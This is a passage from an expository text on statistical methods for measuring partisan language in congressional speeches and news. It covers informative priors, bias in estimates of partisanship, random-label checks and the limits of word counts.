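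The same thing happened in the abortion speeches. Without the informative prior, the Republican top 20 still included "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be". With it, words such as "infant" and "brutal" took their places.

A z-score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size. Ten times as much speech in the same proportions, with a prior ten times as large, would make every z about three times as large. The formula also treats each use of a word as a separate choice. If one Republican senator said "border" 100 times in a long speech, the whole gap in the table would come from one person, and a z of 4 would greatly overstate the evidence. A word list should therefore also show how many speakers used each word.

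Monroe and colleagues also ran a check using a related method that sets most differences to exactly zero. In speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties have little to disagree about, they found only a handful of words with very slight leanings.

### Partisan differences that arise by chance

Large vocabularies also make direct comparisons difficult. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) studied speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. In the prepared texts, 7,732 speakers used 508,352 different two-word phrases a total of 287 million times.

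They define partisanship by a guessing game. An observer who knows how often each party uses every phrase hears a single phrase from an unknown speaker, whom he considers equally likely to belong to either party. Partisanship is the probability that he can expect to assign to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σ q_R ρ + ½ Σ q_D (1 − ρ), where ρ = q_R / (q_R + q_D)

The sums run over all phrases, and q_R and q_D are the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose the phrase. A π of 0.5 means that the parties use each phrase at the same rate. If the only phrases were "death tax" and "estate tax", and Republicans used them 60 and 40 percent of the time while Democrats used them 40 and 60 percent of the time, π would be 0.52.

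The simple way to estimate π is to plug in the observed phrase frequencies, but this estimate is biased upward, and the bias is larger when there is less speech. Suppose both parties draw on exactly the same vocabulary, so π should be 0.5. If every phrase occurs only once in the record, each seems to belong entirely to the party that used it, and the estimate is 1. If every phrase occurs twice and the parties speak equally much, about half the phrases still seem to belong to one party by chance, and the estimate is about 0.75. The estimate can therefore change over the decades just because the amount of speech in Congress changed.

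Gentzkow and colleagues showed the size of the problem by assigning parties to speakers at random. This makes the true value 0.5 in every session, but the simple estimate was far above that and rose and fell with the estimate from the real data. Dropping the rarest 99 percent of phrases still left a significant bias.

They corrected it in two ways. The leave-out estimator scores each speaker's phrases with values of ρ calculated from everyone else's speech, so a phrase that only one person used no longer counts as evidence. Their preferred estimator fits a model of phrase choice with a lasso penalty that shrinks party differences towards zero. It also adjusts for state, region, chamber, gender and whether the speaker's party holds the majority. When parties were assigned at random, both estimators gave values close to 0.5.

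The simple estimate implied that language is no more partisan today than in the past. An index by Jensen and colleagues (2012), which has the same weakness, had suggested that polarisation was rising but had been at least as high in earlier periods. In the corrected series, partisanship is low and nearly flat for more than a century, then climbs steeply after the 1994 election. The probability of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54 percent in 1873–75, 57 percent in 1989–90 and 73 percent in 2007–09. Most of the increase came from how the parties discussed a given topic, not from which topics they chose.

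Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, reached a similar result with a model that is not given party labels. It places senators on a scale according to how they word the same topics. The average gap between the parties was negligible before the 1990s, then grew quickly and peaked around 2010. This is good evidence that the rise does not depend on one statistical method, although the speeches come from the collection Gentzkow and colleagues prepared.

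Some phrases on the list aren't meaningful even when the total has been corrected. For 2007–08, the ten most Republican phrases include "tax increase", which Republicans used 87 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats 20 times, and "illegal immigration", which they used 34 and 7 times. But they also include "reserve balance", from the formula for keeping the rest of one's speaking time. The top Democratic phrase is "dog coalition", from the name of a group of Democratic members. So names and routine phrases are a problem for direct comparisons as well as for classifiers.

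Random labels are also a good test of a classifier's word list. A researcher can shuffle the labels among speakers or outlets, retrain, and see how large the top weights are when there is nothing political to learn. All of a speaker's texts should get the same shuffled label, since they share that person's habits. The same check applies to accuracy. Gentzkow and colleagues note that Peterson and Spirling's accuracy-based measure for the British House of Commons showed significant partisanship even in fictitious data where speech was unrelated to party.

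### What counting misses

"We must grant amnesty" and "we must never grant amnesty" each add one to the count for "amnesty". If both parties say the word equally often, its log-odds ratio is zero, even if one party always supports amnesty and the other always opposes it. Counting pairs such as "no amnesty" captures some of this difference in position, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs, which makes chance differences much more common. The model that Gentzkow and colleagues use also assumes that a speaker's choice of one phrase does not depend on the other phrases in the speech.

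Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) that earlier measures, including comparisons with the language of Congress, can show which way an outlet leans and how strongly, but not how it expresses this. For example, two channels may be equally partisan even though one mostly supports its own side and the other mostly attacks its opponents.

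Dutta and colleagues instead had a language model rate news segments from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, then trained a neural network on those ratings to score more than 400,000 episodes. Eight features, such as blaming a party or reinforcing its views, explained 73 percent of the variation in partisanship. Fox News supported Republican views more than it attacked Democratic ones, while MSNBC and CNN attacked Republican views more than they supported Democratic ones. Counting party names could not show this, because praise and attacks both mention the party. The 73 percent may be somewhat inflated because language models supplied both the features and the ratings, but trained human raters largely agreed with the partisanship ratings.

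Explaining a classifier can therefore add something when the classifier has learned from context. One way to check is to compare its accuracy with that of a model that only counts words. In the Swedish parliament the difference was one percentage point, so explaining the larger model could add little. If a transformer is ten percentage points more accurate on speakers or outlets that were not in its training data, it makes sense to explain the passages that only the transformer classifies correctly. An explanation is also appropriate when the question is about the classifier itself, for example because a platform uses it to label news.

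### Word lists as a guide to reading

A more modest defence is that researchers can use a word list only to decide where to start reading. Evkoski and Pollak take this view of their Slovenian lists. They leave the reading to others, suggesting that political linguists could study how speakers use the listed words, confirm or debunk ideas about each side's ideology, and work out which words carry a message and which are stylistic.

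The abortion speeches show why odd words are worth checking against the text. On one of the simpler measures, "bankruptcy" was among the most Democratic words. Monroe and colleagues traced this seemingly random result to an amendment by the Democratic senator Charles Schumer, meant to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy. That connection would be hard to guess from the word alone. Monroe and colleagues criticise the practice of removing odd words before publishing a list, which would have removed this one.

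For this use, a list doesn't need exact ranks, but the researcher has to read in a way that could show the list is wrong. In the Texas example, someone who reads only left-wing articles will find left-wing arguments about Texas and may conclude that the list was right. The reader needs passages from both sides, drawn at random from all those that contain the word, because the passages with the highest weights are the most likely to fit the classifier's pattern. It also helps to hide the source and mix in words from further down the list. If the reader finds a pattern, such as one side using "border" mainly in connection with crime, the researcher can write it down as a rule and count how often it holds in speeches that weren't used to make the list.
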